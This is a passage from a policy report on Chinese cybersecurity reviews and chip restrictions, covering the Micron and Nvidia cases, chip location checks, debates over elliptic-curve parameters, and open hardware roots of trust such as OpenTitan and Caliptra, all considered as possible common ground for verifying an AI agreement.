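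The office must send its conclusion in writing to the operator or platform under review. It does not have to give the supplier its reasons, or publish the conclusion or the evidence. Reviewers must protect trade secrets and other unpublished information, which helps suppliers but also gives the office a reason to publish very little.

A supplier that thinks the reviewers were biased can complain, but only to the review office or another "relevant department". The measures provide no appeal against the review's conclusion. Chinese companies and individuals can challenge many official decisions under general administrative law. The measures don't rule this out, but there appears to be no public case of a foreign chipmaker trying it.

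### Micron fails a review

The CAC's most important published review of a foreign chipmaker concerned Micron, an American maker of memory and storage chips. The CAC announced on 31 March 2023 that it would review the products Micron sold in China. According to WilmerHale's *China Launches Cybersecurity Review Against Micron* (2023), the review's stated aims included guarding against risks from hidden product problems. The announcement did not mention a pending purchase, so one of the 13 agencies had probably asked for the review.

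DigiChina's *Targeting U.S. Chip Firm Micron, China’s Cybersecurity Reviews Continue to Evolve* (2023) raised the question of whether the CAC would keep examining particular products or start to ban whole companies. The CAC's decision on Sunday 21 May made no exception for any Micron product line. *US Chipmaker Micron Fails China Cybersecurity Review* (Xu, 2023) reported that Micron's products had failed and that operators of critical infrastructure were to stop buying them. The review took about 33 working days, which was within the time allowed for the ordinary procedure and suggests that the agencies agreed.

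The decision did not apply to makers of phones, cars or home computers, and it did not require operators to remove the Micron chips they already had. Caixin's *Micron’s Shares Drop After China Says Its Chips Pose Security Risk* (2023) quotes the CAC as finding "relatively serious" cybersecurity risks. The CAC published no evidence of these risks, and did not name a faulty chip, describe an attack or report that anyone had lost data. Micron's finance chief said the next day that the company did not know what the concern was and that no customer had complained about the security of its products. The US Commerce Department said that the restrictions had no basis in fact. China's foreign ministry defended the decision and accused Washington of economic coercion (McDonald, *‘This is economic coercion and is unacceptable’*, 2023). Without published evidence, nobody outside the process can test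 the security claim, whether or not the review was retaliation for American export controls.

### What the decision cost Micron

WilmerHale put China's share of Micron's revenue at more than 10%. Micron's own estimates of the damage rose quickly. On 22 May its finance chief expected to lose a low to high single-digit percentage of total revenue. By mid-June Micron was including sales through distributors, and it said that companies based in mainland China and Hong Kong accounted for about a quarter of its revenue. Roughly half of that, or about an eighth of total revenue, was at risk.

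Some of these customers were not infrastructure operators. Micron said that government representatives or operators had contacted several of its Chinese customers, including phone makers, about their future use of its chips. A server manufacturer may also go further than the CAC required because it may not know which of its servers will end up in a bank or a power company, and it is easier to use another company's memory in all of them.

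Micron stayed in China, and in June 2023 it announced an investment of 4.3 billion yuan (about $600 million) in its chip-packaging plant in Xi'an. That November, China's commerce minister told Micron's chief executive that the company was welcome to expand. But its server business in China did not recover, and Reuters reported in October 2025 that Micron would stop supplying server chips to data centres there. Micron planned to keep selling to Chinese car and phone makers, and to Chinese companies that ran data centres abroad.

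### Memory is not a root of trust

A memory chip has no endorsement key, signs no attestations and does not decide which code runs. A hostile maker could still design one to return altered data, and solid-state drives, which Micron also sells, are riskier because they contain their own processor and firmware. The rest of the computer can limit the damage from these parts, but there is no comparable protection against a dishonest maker of the security processor. Measured boot would reveal a drive that supplied an altered boot loader, as long as the computer's firmware hashed the copy it ran. On a Hygon server with CSV, a virtual machine's data is encrypted before it reaches the memory chips.

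So the review extends well beyond roots of trust. Even if Chinese and American engineers agreed on the keys, firmware and main chip of a shared verification device, the CAC could still reject it because of an American memory chip.

The CAC has been more cautious about the foreign processors that do contain roots of trust. In October 2024 the Cybersecurity Association of China, an industry body, called for a review of Intel. The association complained of frequent security flaws and described Intel's Management Engine, a small processor that runs beneath the operating system, as a possible backdoor. This was a much more direct complaint about a root of trust than anything the CAC published about Micron, but the CAC does not appear to have opened a review. A sudden ban on Intel would have been harder to carry out than one on Micron, because many Chinese customers still depended on Intel's processors,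 whereas server makers could buy memory from South Korea or from Chinese companies.

The measures remain in use. On 6 August 2026 the CAC opened a review of products from Palo Alto Networks, an American company that sells firewalls and other security equipment. Xinhua's *China's cybersecurity regulator conducts review of Palo Alto Networks products* (2026) gives the aims as keeping critical infrastructure stable, preventing cybersecurity risks and protecting national security, much the same wording as in Micron's case. *China launches review of Palo Alto Networks* (Hess, 2026) places the review in a period of growing tension over technology supply chains and AI. Since January 2026, infrastructure operators that neglect their general security duties have also faced a maximum fine of 10 million yuan, up from 1 million, under an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law.

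### Approved lists and instructions to state companies

Officials replaced case-by-case decisions about ordinary government computers with a list. In December 2023 a state testing body, the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, published its first list of "safe and reliable" processors and operating systems. New purchasing guidelines told government offices above the township level to require "safe and reliable" products. The *Financial Times* reported in March 2024 that the list had 18 processors, all from Chinese companies and none from Intel or AMD. The operating systems were Chinese products based on Linux, so the list in effect extended the rule against Windows 8 to all versions of Windows.

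To get on the list, a company must submit its complete development documents and code. The centre's main criterion is how much of the design, development and production takes place in China. Some approved chips run x86 or Arm software, so a foreign instruction set does not disqualify a chip. A processor derived from an American design can therefore qualify if a Chinese company now develops it, which has helped Hygon grow.

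The code requirement is another obstacle for foreign companies. The Cryptography Law's ban on official demands for source code does not help them, because applying for a place on the list is voluntary. A company that refuses to hand over its code loses government customers. Researchers at the security company Recorded Future have identified the centre as part of the Ministry of State Security. If they are right, applicants are giving the design of their products to an intelligence service.

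State-owned companies receive their instructions less publicly. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2024 that officials had told the largest telecom carriers to phase out foreign processors from the core of their networks by 2027. The industry ministry ordered the carriers to count the non-Chinese chips in their networks and draw up timetables for replacing them. An earlier directive, Document 79, also gave state-owned companies in finance, energy and other sectors until 2027 to replace foreign software.

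Reuters reported a similar instruction for AI chips in November 2025, under which new data centres with any state funding could use only domestic chips. Owners of projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips already installed or cancel plans to buy them, while regulators would decide case by case on projects further along. Reuters could not establish whether the instruction applied throughout China or only in some provinces. A private company allowed to import an American accelerator under the cryptography rules could therefore lose that option by accepting a local government subsidy.

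| Measure | Who must follow it | What they must do | What the government published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micron decision, 2023 | Operators of critical infrastructure | Stop buying Micron products | The result, without evidence |
| "Safe and reliable" lists, from 2023 | Government offices above township level | Require approved processors and operating systems | The lists |
| Telecom order, reported in 2024 | The largest carriers | Replace foreign processors in core networks by 2027 | Nothing |
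| Data-centre directive, reported in 2025 | Data centres with state funding | Use domestic AI chips | Nothing |

Unpublished instructions are hard for a foreign company to challenge or even to read. They are also easier to relax than a law, because the government can make an exception without announcing it.

### Nvidia and the alleged backdoors

All these measures concern where a product comes from or who supplies it. In 2025 the CAC objected to the possibility that an American AI chip could report its own location, a capability closer to verification hardware.

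The American company Nvidia made the H20 AI chip for China after the United States restricted its faster chips. The US government blocked the H20 as well in April 2025 but reversed that decision in July. On 31 July the CAC summoned Nvidia to discuss security risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the chip. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the CAC justified the summons by saying that US lawmakers had called for exported chips to have tracking and location features, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) adds that Nvidia had to submit an explanation and supporting documents.

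The CAC based the summons on China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. It did not invoke the Cybersecurity Review Measures, so the summons was not a review like Micron's, and no time limits applied.

The American proposals included a bill, introduced by Senator Tom Cotton in May 2025, that would have the Commerce Department require a way of verifying the location of export-controlled AI chips. Trivium China's *CAC targets Nvidia’s H20 chip over “backdoor” concerns* (2025) mentions a proposal from Representative Bill Foster for tracking functions to prevent smuggling to China. The US government's AI Action Plan, published about a week before the summons, also recommended exploring location checks.

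### How a location check works

A location check can use the same keys as attestation and the same kind of challenge, sent from a server in a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so the time the chip takes to return its signed answer limits how far it can be from the server.

Suppose an exporter has permission to install a chip in Singapore. A server there sends the chip a challenge and receives a valid answer after 4 milliseconds. The signal had at most 2 milliseconds to travel each way, so the chip is within about 400 km of the server. If it were in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, the answer would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the answer, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't make it arrive sooner. The method depends on a sound root of trust, because it fails if someone extracts the chip's private key and leaves a copy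 in Singapore.

This procedure does not stop the chip from working. Remote shutdown needs another function, such as firmware that blocks startup without a valid licence. The CAC had some reason to mention location reporting and remote shutdown together, because Foster also wanted to prevent unlicensed chips from starting. A Chinese buyer could reasonably fear that a chip that reported its location to an American company would later receive a shutdown order.

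### Nvidia's answer

Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoor that would let anyone access or control them remotely. In August 2025 its security chief publicly argued against all kill switches, because hackers and hostile governments could exploit them. That put Nvidia at odds with some American lawmakers as well as the CAC.

The CAC has published nothing that contradicts the denial, and it does not appear to have published Nvidia's documents or a conclusion. But Nvidia's statement could not settle the matter for a Chinese buyer, because it described the chips only as they were in 2025. Nvidia could add functions later through a firmware update, and might have to if Congress passed a law requiring them.

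Two later events made tracking more concrete. In August 2025 Reuters reported that American investigators had hidden trackers in some shipments of servers with AI chips, to catch companies that diverted them to China. In December Nvidia confirmed that it had built software that can estimate where its chips are, partly from how long they take to answer Nvidia's servers. Data-centre owners could choose whether to install it, and Nvidia said it could not shut anything down.

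### From the H20 to the H200

After the summons, the authorities sent companies notices discouraging them from using the H20, but did not publicly ban it. The notices advised most strongly against using it for government or national security work, whether by state or private companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the CAC had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had made for China.

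In January 2026 the United States began to consider applications to export the H200, a much faster chip than the H20, to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Each company could buy up to 100,000 chips, according to *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网.

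Beijing let in far fewer chips than the United States had allowed. By late August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, a tenth of the number Washington had approved for them. *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026) noted that Nvidia left China out of its forecast for the next quarter even though deliveries had begun. Nvidia nevertheless sold $2.4 billion worth of these chips there in the three months to 25 October. But in November about 600,000 H200s were still in Hong Kong because China had withheld approval for large-scale imports. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said shipments had stopped but gave no reason.

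This record is an imperfect test of how China would receive verification features. The CAC objected to a feature that the H20 was not known to have, and the government has restricted the H200 while it wants to depend less on American technology in general. A chip that could not report its location might have met the same resistance. The proposals before Congress were also one-sided. An American company would hold the keys, and the purpose was to enforce export controls against China. Nobody had offered Beijing a location check that Chinese engineers could inspect or that also applied to American data centres.

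Chinese companies seem much less worried than their government about Nvidia's root of trust. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China.

If each accelerator uses about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is roughly a million accelerators. Their buyers accepted American keys and firmware to get more computing power, and many also had to evade American export controls.

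### Location checks at the end of 2026

Location checks have meanwhile started to enter commercial practice outside China. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that companies renting out its advanced chips would have to use a tool to verify their users' identity and location, according to ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026). Nvidia will also apply a Commerce Department licensing rule to data centres worldwide that provide computing power to restricted countries, including China. Unlike the 2025 proposals, which concerned the chip itself, these checks concern the customer who rents it.

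Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad will therefore encounter American verification tools even if China imports no more Nvidia chips. Chinese state media already present the tighter controls as hostile. In Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), Chinese experts accuse US officials of stretching the definition of national security, and the newspaper predicts in its headline a faster shift to domestic chips. Nanos and colleagues wrote on 4 December that Washington had changed its chip policy since mid-November and that more legislation was coming. For now, the verification tools Chinese companies know best are those an American supplier uses to decide whether to serve them.

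## Security or industrial policy: what the evidence shows

When Beijing held back Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, it may have feared American control over them or wanted their buyers to order from Chinese companies. Almost everything China has done about roots of trust since 1999 is open to the same two explanations. The motive matters for an AI agreement because a better design can address a fear of foreign control, but it will not satisfy a government that mainly wants orders for its own chipmakers.

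### Three explanations

The security explanation is that Chinese leaders restrict foreign technology because they think a hostile government could use it against them. Webster, who had taken part in US-China talks, told a US congressional commission that Chinese leaders saw some foreign dependencies as potential threats to national security and to the regime's survival. Chinese media had used the name "eight guardian warriors" for a group of US firms with a deep presence in China's networks, including Cisco, Intel and Microsoft. In Webster's experience, Snowden's disclosures intensified the concern. Documents that journalists published in 2014 showed that NSA staff had intercepted network equipment on its way to foreign buyers and tampered with it, and that the agency had broken into Huawei's servers.

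The rival explanation is that security is a cover for helping domestic suppliers and hurting foreign ones. The Cato Institute's *Cybersecurity or Protectionism* argues from the pattern of subsidies and trade restrictions that both the US and Chinese governments care less about cybersecurity than about industrial policy.

A third view is that Chinese policy does not separate the two aims. ECIPE's *China’s Technology Protectionism and Its Non-negotiable Rationales* finds commercial aims so mixed with national security and public order that the restrictions become harder to negotiate away. According to the Washington think tank ITIF (2025), China's "technology security" strategy starts with preserving competitive advantages and then turns to making up for technological weaknesses. The National Security Law of 2015 also includes sustainable economic development in its definition of national security.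 An official who accepts that definition can regard dependence on Intel as a threat even if Intel's chips are flawless.

### Testing the explanations

The first two explanations predict different things.

| Question | If the aim is security | If the aim is domestic industry |
|---|---|---|
| Would inspection or Chinese keys be enough? | Yes, if they remove foreign control | No, because a foreign company still makes the sale |
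| Can foreign-owned companies qualify? | Perhaps, after strict checks | No, or only by sharing their technology |
| When do new restrictions appear? | After signs of danger | During trade disputes, or when Chinese rivals need orders |
| Do Chinese products face equal scrutiny? | Yes | No |

Windows 10 China Government Edition is the best test of whether Chinese keys alone would satisfy Beijing. Microsoft made concessions on updates and encryption, but the government's approved lists from 2023 contained only Chinese operating systems. This counts against that idea, though a security official could fairly answer that Microsoft still wrote the code.

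The Hygon licence suggests an industrial motive, because a government worried mainly about hidden circuits had little reason to trust chips designed by an American company. The security case for the licence is that the practical alternative was an Intel or AMD server without even the Chinese algorithms. The TPCM is better evidence of real security concerns, because it addresses a weakness in the TPM and TCM. Its architecture standard also lets a manufacturer use a foreign TPM for the cryptography, which would be odd if the standard were meant as a trade barrier.

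Foreign-owned companies reportedly could not get cryptographic products certified before 2020. The Cryptography Law now promises them equal treatment, but the approved lists favour processors designed and made in China. This is weaker evidence of protectionism than it looks, because a foreign government can pressure a parent company even if its subsidiary builds the chips in China.

The timing of China's measures is mixed evidence. The 1999 order, the ruling against foreign TPMs and the TCM all came before Snowden's disclosures, so the disclosures can't have started the policy. The security reviews announced in May 2014 came less than a year after the disclosures, but also three days after the US charged Chinese officers with spying. The Micron review looks more like part of a trade dispute, because it began within six months of sweeping American export controls and concerned memory chips,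 which hold no root of trust. The CAC summoned Nvidia after American proposals to track chips, but also in the month that the US let H20 sales resume, when Chinese chipmakers stood to lose orders.

Trade pressure has also made Beijing retreat. The China Project's *China and the Eight Guardian Warriors of American tech* (2017) describes rules that would have required banks to use "secure and controllable" technology. The US commerce secretary, Penny Pritzker, met Premier Li Keqiang amid a threat of trade litigation, and the government soon announced that it would suspend the rules. Beijing still kept the aim, and in October 2015 China's insurance regulator used the same phrase in draft rules of its own.

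Chinese companies also face scrutiny. They must submit their code to get onto the approved lists, and the CAC has reviewed Didi. But no Chinese processor is publicly known to have failed a security review. The industry body that called for a review of Intel complained of frequent flaws, yet the flaw that German researchers found in Loongson's processors in 2026 does not appear to have led to a review. The reported order that state-funded data centres use domestic AI chips selects chips by origin, without comparing their security.

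The record supports the view that China really fears foreign control, especially in government and military systems, but that fear doesn't explain how broad the restrictions are. The third view fits more of the evidence than the other two, but it is also harder to refute because almost any restriction on a foreign product serves one aim or the other. Its most useful prediction is that inspection will never fully satisfy China while a foreign supplier can stop deliveries.

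### The office-device standard

The clearest case of the two aims coming apart concerns printers. GB/T 29244-2024 is a recommended national standard for the security of machines that print, scan, fax or copy. On 16 April 2022 the China Electronic Standardization Institute, the national computer emergency team, a state research centre and three Chinese manufacturers proposed it to the national committee for security standards. According to SESEC's *New cybersecurity standard affects overseas office device enterprises*, they argued that printing technology had outgrown two existing standards, which also neglected risks in the supply chain. The first draft applied to government purchasing and operators of critical infrastructure. It required suppliers to:

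- design, develop, produce and maintain the devices in China
- use key components designed and made in China, including the main control chip and laser scanner but also capacitors, resistors and motors
- avoid outside technology with a record of supply interruptions for political, diplomatic or trade reasons
- include a TCM that followed the Chinese specification

Few foreign suppliers could have met these terms, so the draft would have shut most of them out of government purchasing. Some of the terms make sense as security measures. The main control chip handles every page that a ministry prints, and a hostile manufacturer could design it to keep copies. The rule on supply interruptions also addresses a real danger, though it would punish companies for their governments' decisions. But the draft's list also includes resistors and motors, which can't store documents or take commands from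 abroad. The Chinese manufacturers that helped write the list would have been among the main beneficiaries.

The TCM requirement also had limited security value, because the printer's maker would still write the start-up code that a TCM has to trust. A TCM would help detect firmware changes made by an outsider, but so would the TPMs that foreign makers already used in their better models.

Foreign manufacturers objected, and the committee revised the draft over several rounds. The version it released for comment on 25 August 2023 no longer required a domestic supply chain or mentioned political interruptions. It also extended the standard to all office devices, whoever bought them. SESEC reported at the time that this version had dropped the TCM from the article on firmware security. Suppliers could not be sure it would stay out, and arguments over the TCM continued until the final text of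 29 September 2024 made it optional.

Foreign companies won the TCM argument on cost, without having to prove that their printers were safe. This suggests that the requirement was open to commercial bargaining from the start. A more favourable reading is that the committee may have replaced some rules about origin with better tests, since the August draft changed the testing chapter far more than the requirements chapter. This is hard to tell because SESEC does not describe the new tests.

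World Trade Organization rules may have helped the foreign side. Sheehan and Feldgoise (2023), in *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards*, explain that members must use international standards instead of domestic ones when setting requirements for market entry. China had voted for TPM 2.0 as an international standard in 2015, which made it awkward to insist on the TCM. But the rules allow exceptions for national security and government purchasing, so a formal complaint might have failed. Sheehan and Feldgoise also give an example of disguised protectionism that gets around the rules, in which China pushes a domestic standard through a weak international body and then requires the "international" version at home. They find little sign, however, that China manipulates standards bodies widely. Of fifteen submissions from US industry groups and other private organisations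 to a government inquiry, only one described a case of undue Chinese influence.

### Who chose the numbers?

Distrust of American algorithms is the oldest technical argument for Chinese ones. The P-256 curve, which ECDSA commonly uses, consists of the points that satisfy

y² = x³ − 3x + b

where all arithmetic is modulo a large prime p. Somebody has to choose b. Almost any choice that passes the standard tests should be safe, but there might be rare values that let someone with secret knowledge recover private keys.

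The US standards agency NIST published P-256 in 2000 with a 160-bit "seed" whose SHA-1 hash determines b. The NSA had supplied the seed without explaining it. The hash stops anyone from choosing a weak b first and working back to a seed, but the NSA could have tried many seeds until one produced a weak b. Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2014) showed in *How to manipulate curve standards* that such a search is practical. They made up a harmless property to stand in for a secret weakness, one that only about one curve in four billion has. They found a seed for a suitable 256-bit curve within seven hours, using their own hashing procedure and 41 graphics cards.

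Others shared China's suspicion. In 2005, a German-led group called Brainpool described the unexplained seeds as a "major issue", according to SafeCurves' *Rigidity*. Cook (2026) recalls in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that the NSA did put a backdoor into another standard, the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG.

Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) reported in October that the NIST curve seeds came from timestamps. Jerry Solinas, the NSA employee who produced them, had wrongly remembered hashing a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", though he couldn't recall the exact words. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, reproduced the result and explains how the program worked. It started drand48, an ordinary random number generator, from the computer's clock and tested the output 20 bytes at a time. For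 P-256, the clock read 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, and the 1,842nd candidate became the published seed.

This leaves little room for a deliberate choice. Suppose the NSA could have picked any second in 1997 or 1998 and any of the first 16 usable candidates from that second. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, so it had about a billion options, or 2³⁰. In 2017 Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange described a way to plant a weakness that needed 2⁷⁰ options, about a trillion times as many. Valsorda's count rules that method out. The NSA could only just have found a weakness that occurs in one curve in a billion, but researchers would probably have noticed anything so common in 25 years of study. The program also skipped about half of the seeds that should have qualified, and nobody knows why. A backdoor is now much less plausible, but not impossible.

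The origin of SM2's curve is less well documented. Its equation has the same form as P-256's, and its prime has a regular pattern that speeds up arithmetic, so the main unexplained number is again b. Bernstein and colleagues list it among curves that came with no justification. DiSSECT's *OSCAA SM2*, an entry in a database of curves at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, notes that the standard recommends one curve without specifying how it was generated. The first part of the national standard, *GB/T 32918.1-2016*, sets out how to check a curve against known weaknesses. An appendix describes how to derive a curve from a seed so that others can verify the derivation, but the seed is optional, and China does not appear to have published one for the curve it recommends.

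SafeCurves calls this kind of curve "trivially manipulatable", because whoever publishes it can choose any b that passes the public tests. It applies the label to a French government curve from 2011. According to DiSSECT's *ANSSI FRP256v1*, the French agency said little more about that curve than that it was random and met the usual criteria. SafeCurves does not rate SM2, but SM2 fits its definition. To show how easy the manipulation is, Bernstein and colleagues started from a b with a conspicuous pattern and repeatedly added one until the curve passed, which took 1,131 steps and 78 minutes on a single processor core.

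None of this shows that SM2 is weak, and nobody has published a practical attack on its curve. China has not explained how it chose SM2's numbers, so its objection to P-256 seems to have been about who chose the numbers rather than the lack of an explanation. That is a reasonable security concern for China, but it gives everyone else the same reason to distrust SM2. Beijing could easily reduce that distrust by publishing how it chose the curve's parameter b, if the records still exist.

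### Western bans on Chinese equipment

Chinese officials can point out that Western governments have acted similarly. In 2012 a US House of Representatives committee advised American companies not to buy network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, but published little evidence of wrongdoing. Congress barred federal agencies from buying the two companies' equipment in 2018, and the US communications regulator stopped approving their new products for sale in 2022. In 2024 Germany's mobile operators agreed with the government to remove Chinese components from the core of their 5G networks by the end of 2026.

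Britain made the most extensive attempt to inspect Huawei's products before deciding to remove them. In 2010 Huawei opened a centre near Oxford where security-cleared staff examined its source code under the supervision of British intelligence. In 2019 the centre's oversight board reported serious defects in Huawei's software, which British officials attributed to poor engineering and not to the Chinese state. The inspectors also struggled to confirm that British networks were running the code they had read. In 2020, after new American export controls made Huawei's chip supply uncertain, Britain ordered operators to remove the company's equipment from 5G networks by the end of 2027.

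So a government can have real security fears and still exclude a supplier because of its nationality, keep the evidence secret and decide that inspection isn't enough. When China does these things, it doesn't prove that security is a pretext. The similarity also doesn't prove that China has the same motives as Britain, or that either country judged the risk correctly. Both sides could be protecting their industries, as the Cato Institute argues.

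But China's restrictions have helped domestic companies more often than American restrictions have, and some of those companies helped draft the rules. The United States had no major manufacturer of mobile network radio equipment when it excluded Huawei, so much of the lost business went to Ericsson and Nokia in Europe and Samsung in South Korea. American courts also give an excluded company some chance to test the evidence, while Micron had no comparable route in China. Huawei sued over the 2018 ban and lost, but in 2021 another Chinese company, Xiaomi, was removed from a Pentagon list that would have barred American investment in it, after a judge found the government's case badly flawed.

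### What each motive would accept

If Beijing's main concern is security, negotiators can meet it largely through design. China would need to inspect the hardware and firmware, hold a key that nobody abroad could revoke, and be sure that the device could not be shut down remotely. It would also want enough spare devices inside China to keep the system running if Washington stopped exports. These conditions are demanding, but the United States could ask for the same ones without either side losing anything.

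If China's motive were industrial, the appropriate response would be a commercial bargain. Chinese companies might want a share of the manufacturing, licences to foreign designs or easier access to foreign chips. The suspended bank rules and the office-device standard suggest that Beijing will make concessions on such matters if it gets enough in return. There is no similar public example of Beijing allowing foreign roots of trust in military systems or systems that hold state secrets, and negotiators should not expect it to do so in exchange for chip orders.

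If China's security and industrial aims can't be separated, it would probably also insist on being able to make the device without foreign help if cooperation ended. This demand is the hardest to meet because it means transferring technology. American officials who watched Hygon continue after AMD withdrew would see a verification device as another way for Chinese companies to acquire a foreign design.

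Negotiators could learn something about China's motive by offering it a choice between two deals. In the first, Chinese engineers would get full inspection rights and a Chinese key, but a company in a third country would make every device. In the second, a Chinese company would make half of the devices, but inspection rights would be weaker. A government concerned mainly with security should prefer the first deal. Beijing might ask for the best parts of both, but its order of priorities would still be informative.

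The commercial stakes also depend on what the agreement covers. A separate monitoring device would be a small product compared with AI accelerators, and a data centre could attach it to chips from either Huawei or Nvidia. An agreement that required one company's root of trust inside every accelerator would determine who could sell accelerators. Chinese chipmakers would have good reason to oppose that even if the security were perfect.

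## 2018 to 2026: open RISC-V designs as possible common ground

A root of trust that no company owned would avoid part of this commercial fight, because Huawei and Nvidia could both build it into their accelerators. If the design were also public, engineers in both countries could inspect the circuits and firmware before relying on them. The most advanced projects of this kind use RISC-V, an instruction set that any company may use without paying for a licence.

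### Instruction set, processor and root of trust

An instruction set defines the commands that a processor carries out. Intel and AMD hold the rights to x86, which is why AMD and its Chinese partner needed two joint ventures to make Hygon's chips. RISC-V is an open instruction set, so a Chinese company can make a RISC-V processor without anyone's permission. The company can also keep the processor's design secret, because RISC-V specifies what each instruction does but not the circuits that carry it out, so a RISC-V chip may be no easier to inspect than one from Intel.

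An open processor design includes the circuits as well, published as source code. Chipmakers use design software to turn this code into a layout for a factory. An open root of trust also needs published cryptographic circuits, key storage and start-up code, and a procedure for deciding whose signatures the chip accepts.

RISC-V began at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2010. Switzer recounts in *The Next Pandemic Could Be Digital* (2023) that the founding members of its governing body in 2015 included the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Google and IBM. The organisation later moved from the United States to Switzerland so that American limits on technology transfer would not apply to members such as Huawei and Alibaba. The move helps keep the standard available, but American members are still subject to American export controls.

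### OpenTitan

Google started OpenTitan in 2018 with lowRISC, a non-profit company that grew out of the University of Cambridge. The university describes lowRISC as a neutral home for the project. Under OpenTitan's published rules, a Governing Board agrees the technical plans and a Technical Committee makes the design decisions to carry them out. Anyone can read or copy the design, but lowRISC's *Adopting best-in-class secure hardware becomes easier, faster and more affordable* explains that the partners who pay for the project also steer it.

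The first OpenTitan chip, Earl Grey, is a separate security chip. According to OpenTitan's datasheet, it has a small 32-bit RISC-V core called Ibex, which runs at 100 MHz. A second core runs the same instructions in step with it, so a fault affecting only one core shows up as a mismatch. The chip also has circuits for AES and for two families of hash functions, a random number generator, and a programmable accelerator for RSA and elliptic curves.

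OpenTitan divides control between a "Silicon Creator", whose keys go into the chip at the factory, and a "Silicon Owner", who can change during the chip's life. OpenTitan's *Secure Boot* describes the sequence:

1. The processor runs code in read-only memory (ROM), which nobody can change after manufacture.
2. The ROM hashes the next piece of code, the ROM extension, and checks the Creator's signatures on it.
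3. The ROM extension checks the boot loader against the Owner's keys.
4. The boot loader starts the rest of the Owner's software, which the Creator does not need to sign.

On the chip now on sale, the ROM extension needs two signatures, one made with ECDSA and one with SLH-DSA, an algorithm meant to withstand quantum computers. The Creator can replace the extension later by signing a new version, and can restrict a signature to particular chips. Restricting signatures is useful for testing, but it would also let a dishonest Creator prepare special firmware for one customer.

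A buyer can reduce this dependence. OpenTitan's *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)* explains that the factory can install the keys of an owner who then acts as the Creator. Buyers of ordinary chips get weaker protection from the procedure in OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer*. The current owner signs a command to unlock the chip, and either that owner or the Creator then endorses the new owner's keys. The Creator can't unlock a chip that already has an owner, so it can't use this procedure to take over a chip in service.

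The Creator also certifies each chip's identity key. The factory can let the chip generate its own secrets or, more quickly, generate them on another machine and inject them. OpenTitan's *Device Attestation* allows both methods. A foreign verifier should insist that the chip generate its own, because an injected secret has existed outside the chip, where somebody could have kept a copy. An owner can also add a certificate from its own authority, but this would help only the owner, not a foreign verifier.

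Google announced in March 2026 that Chromebooks with an OpenTitan chip, made by the Taiwanese company Nuvoton, were on sale (*OpenTitan shipping in production*, 2026). It expected to start using the chip in its data centres later that year and had begun work on a second generation. OpenTitan also has a version for building into larger chips. The chip designer Rivos announced in October 2025 that it had securely installed keys in a root of trust based on this version, according to OpenTitan's timeline.

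Outsiders have tested the manufactured chip as well as its source code. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* describes work on both engineering samples and production chips, assuming a strong attacker. The German institute's tests led to several measures to harden the design. The institute's *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* adds that the work aimed to identify the chip's key vulnerabilities. No TPCM is publicly known to have had as much outside scrutiny, though Fraunhofer worked with the companies that designed the chip.

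### Caliptra

Caliptra is a block of security circuits that chipmakers build into a processor, accelerator or storage controller. An attacker would find it much harder to tap or replace the wiring inside a single chip than the wires between a processor and a separate security chip. Microsoft, AMD, Google and Nvidia set up the project in 2022, according to *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025). The complete version has 1,640,145 logic gates, about 62% of them for cryptography and handling keys. It is tiny compared with a modern AI accelerator, which has tens of billions of transistors.

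The specification comes from CHIPS Alliance (2024), a Linux Foundation project for open chip designs. In the simpler of its two modes, Caliptra starts as follows:

1. Caliptra's ROM and the main chip's own start-up code begin together, and the main chip waits until Caliptra is ready.
2. The main chip hands over Caliptra's firmware. The ROM checks it, measures it and starts it.
3. Each piece of the main chip's firmware sends Caliptra a hash of the next piece before running it.
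4. Caliptra signs a report of these measurements when a verifier asks for one.

As with a TPM, the third step depends on the main chip sending accurate hashes. Version 2.0, from July 2025, added a mode in which Caliptra receives the main chip's firmware, checks it and controls whether it can run. This brings Caliptra closer to a TPCM, though it does not search the memory of a running system.

Caliptra also ties each key to the firmware that uses it. It combines a secret stored in the chip's fuses with a hash of the next piece of firmware, then derives a new secret and key pair. The earlier stage certifies the new public key, includes the hash in the certificate and keeps its own secret hidden. With the toy hash function from the measured boot example, a secret of 29 and a firmware measurement of 41 combine to make 2941, which hashes to 31. Firmware with a measurement of 52 gives 2952, which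 hashes to 42. That firmware can't compute 31 because it has no access to 29.

This partly addresses the concern that a supplier will sign special firmware for one customer. Such firmware would pass the signature check, but its certificate would contain a hash that didn't match any published version. The protection works only if the ROM does the first hashing correctly.

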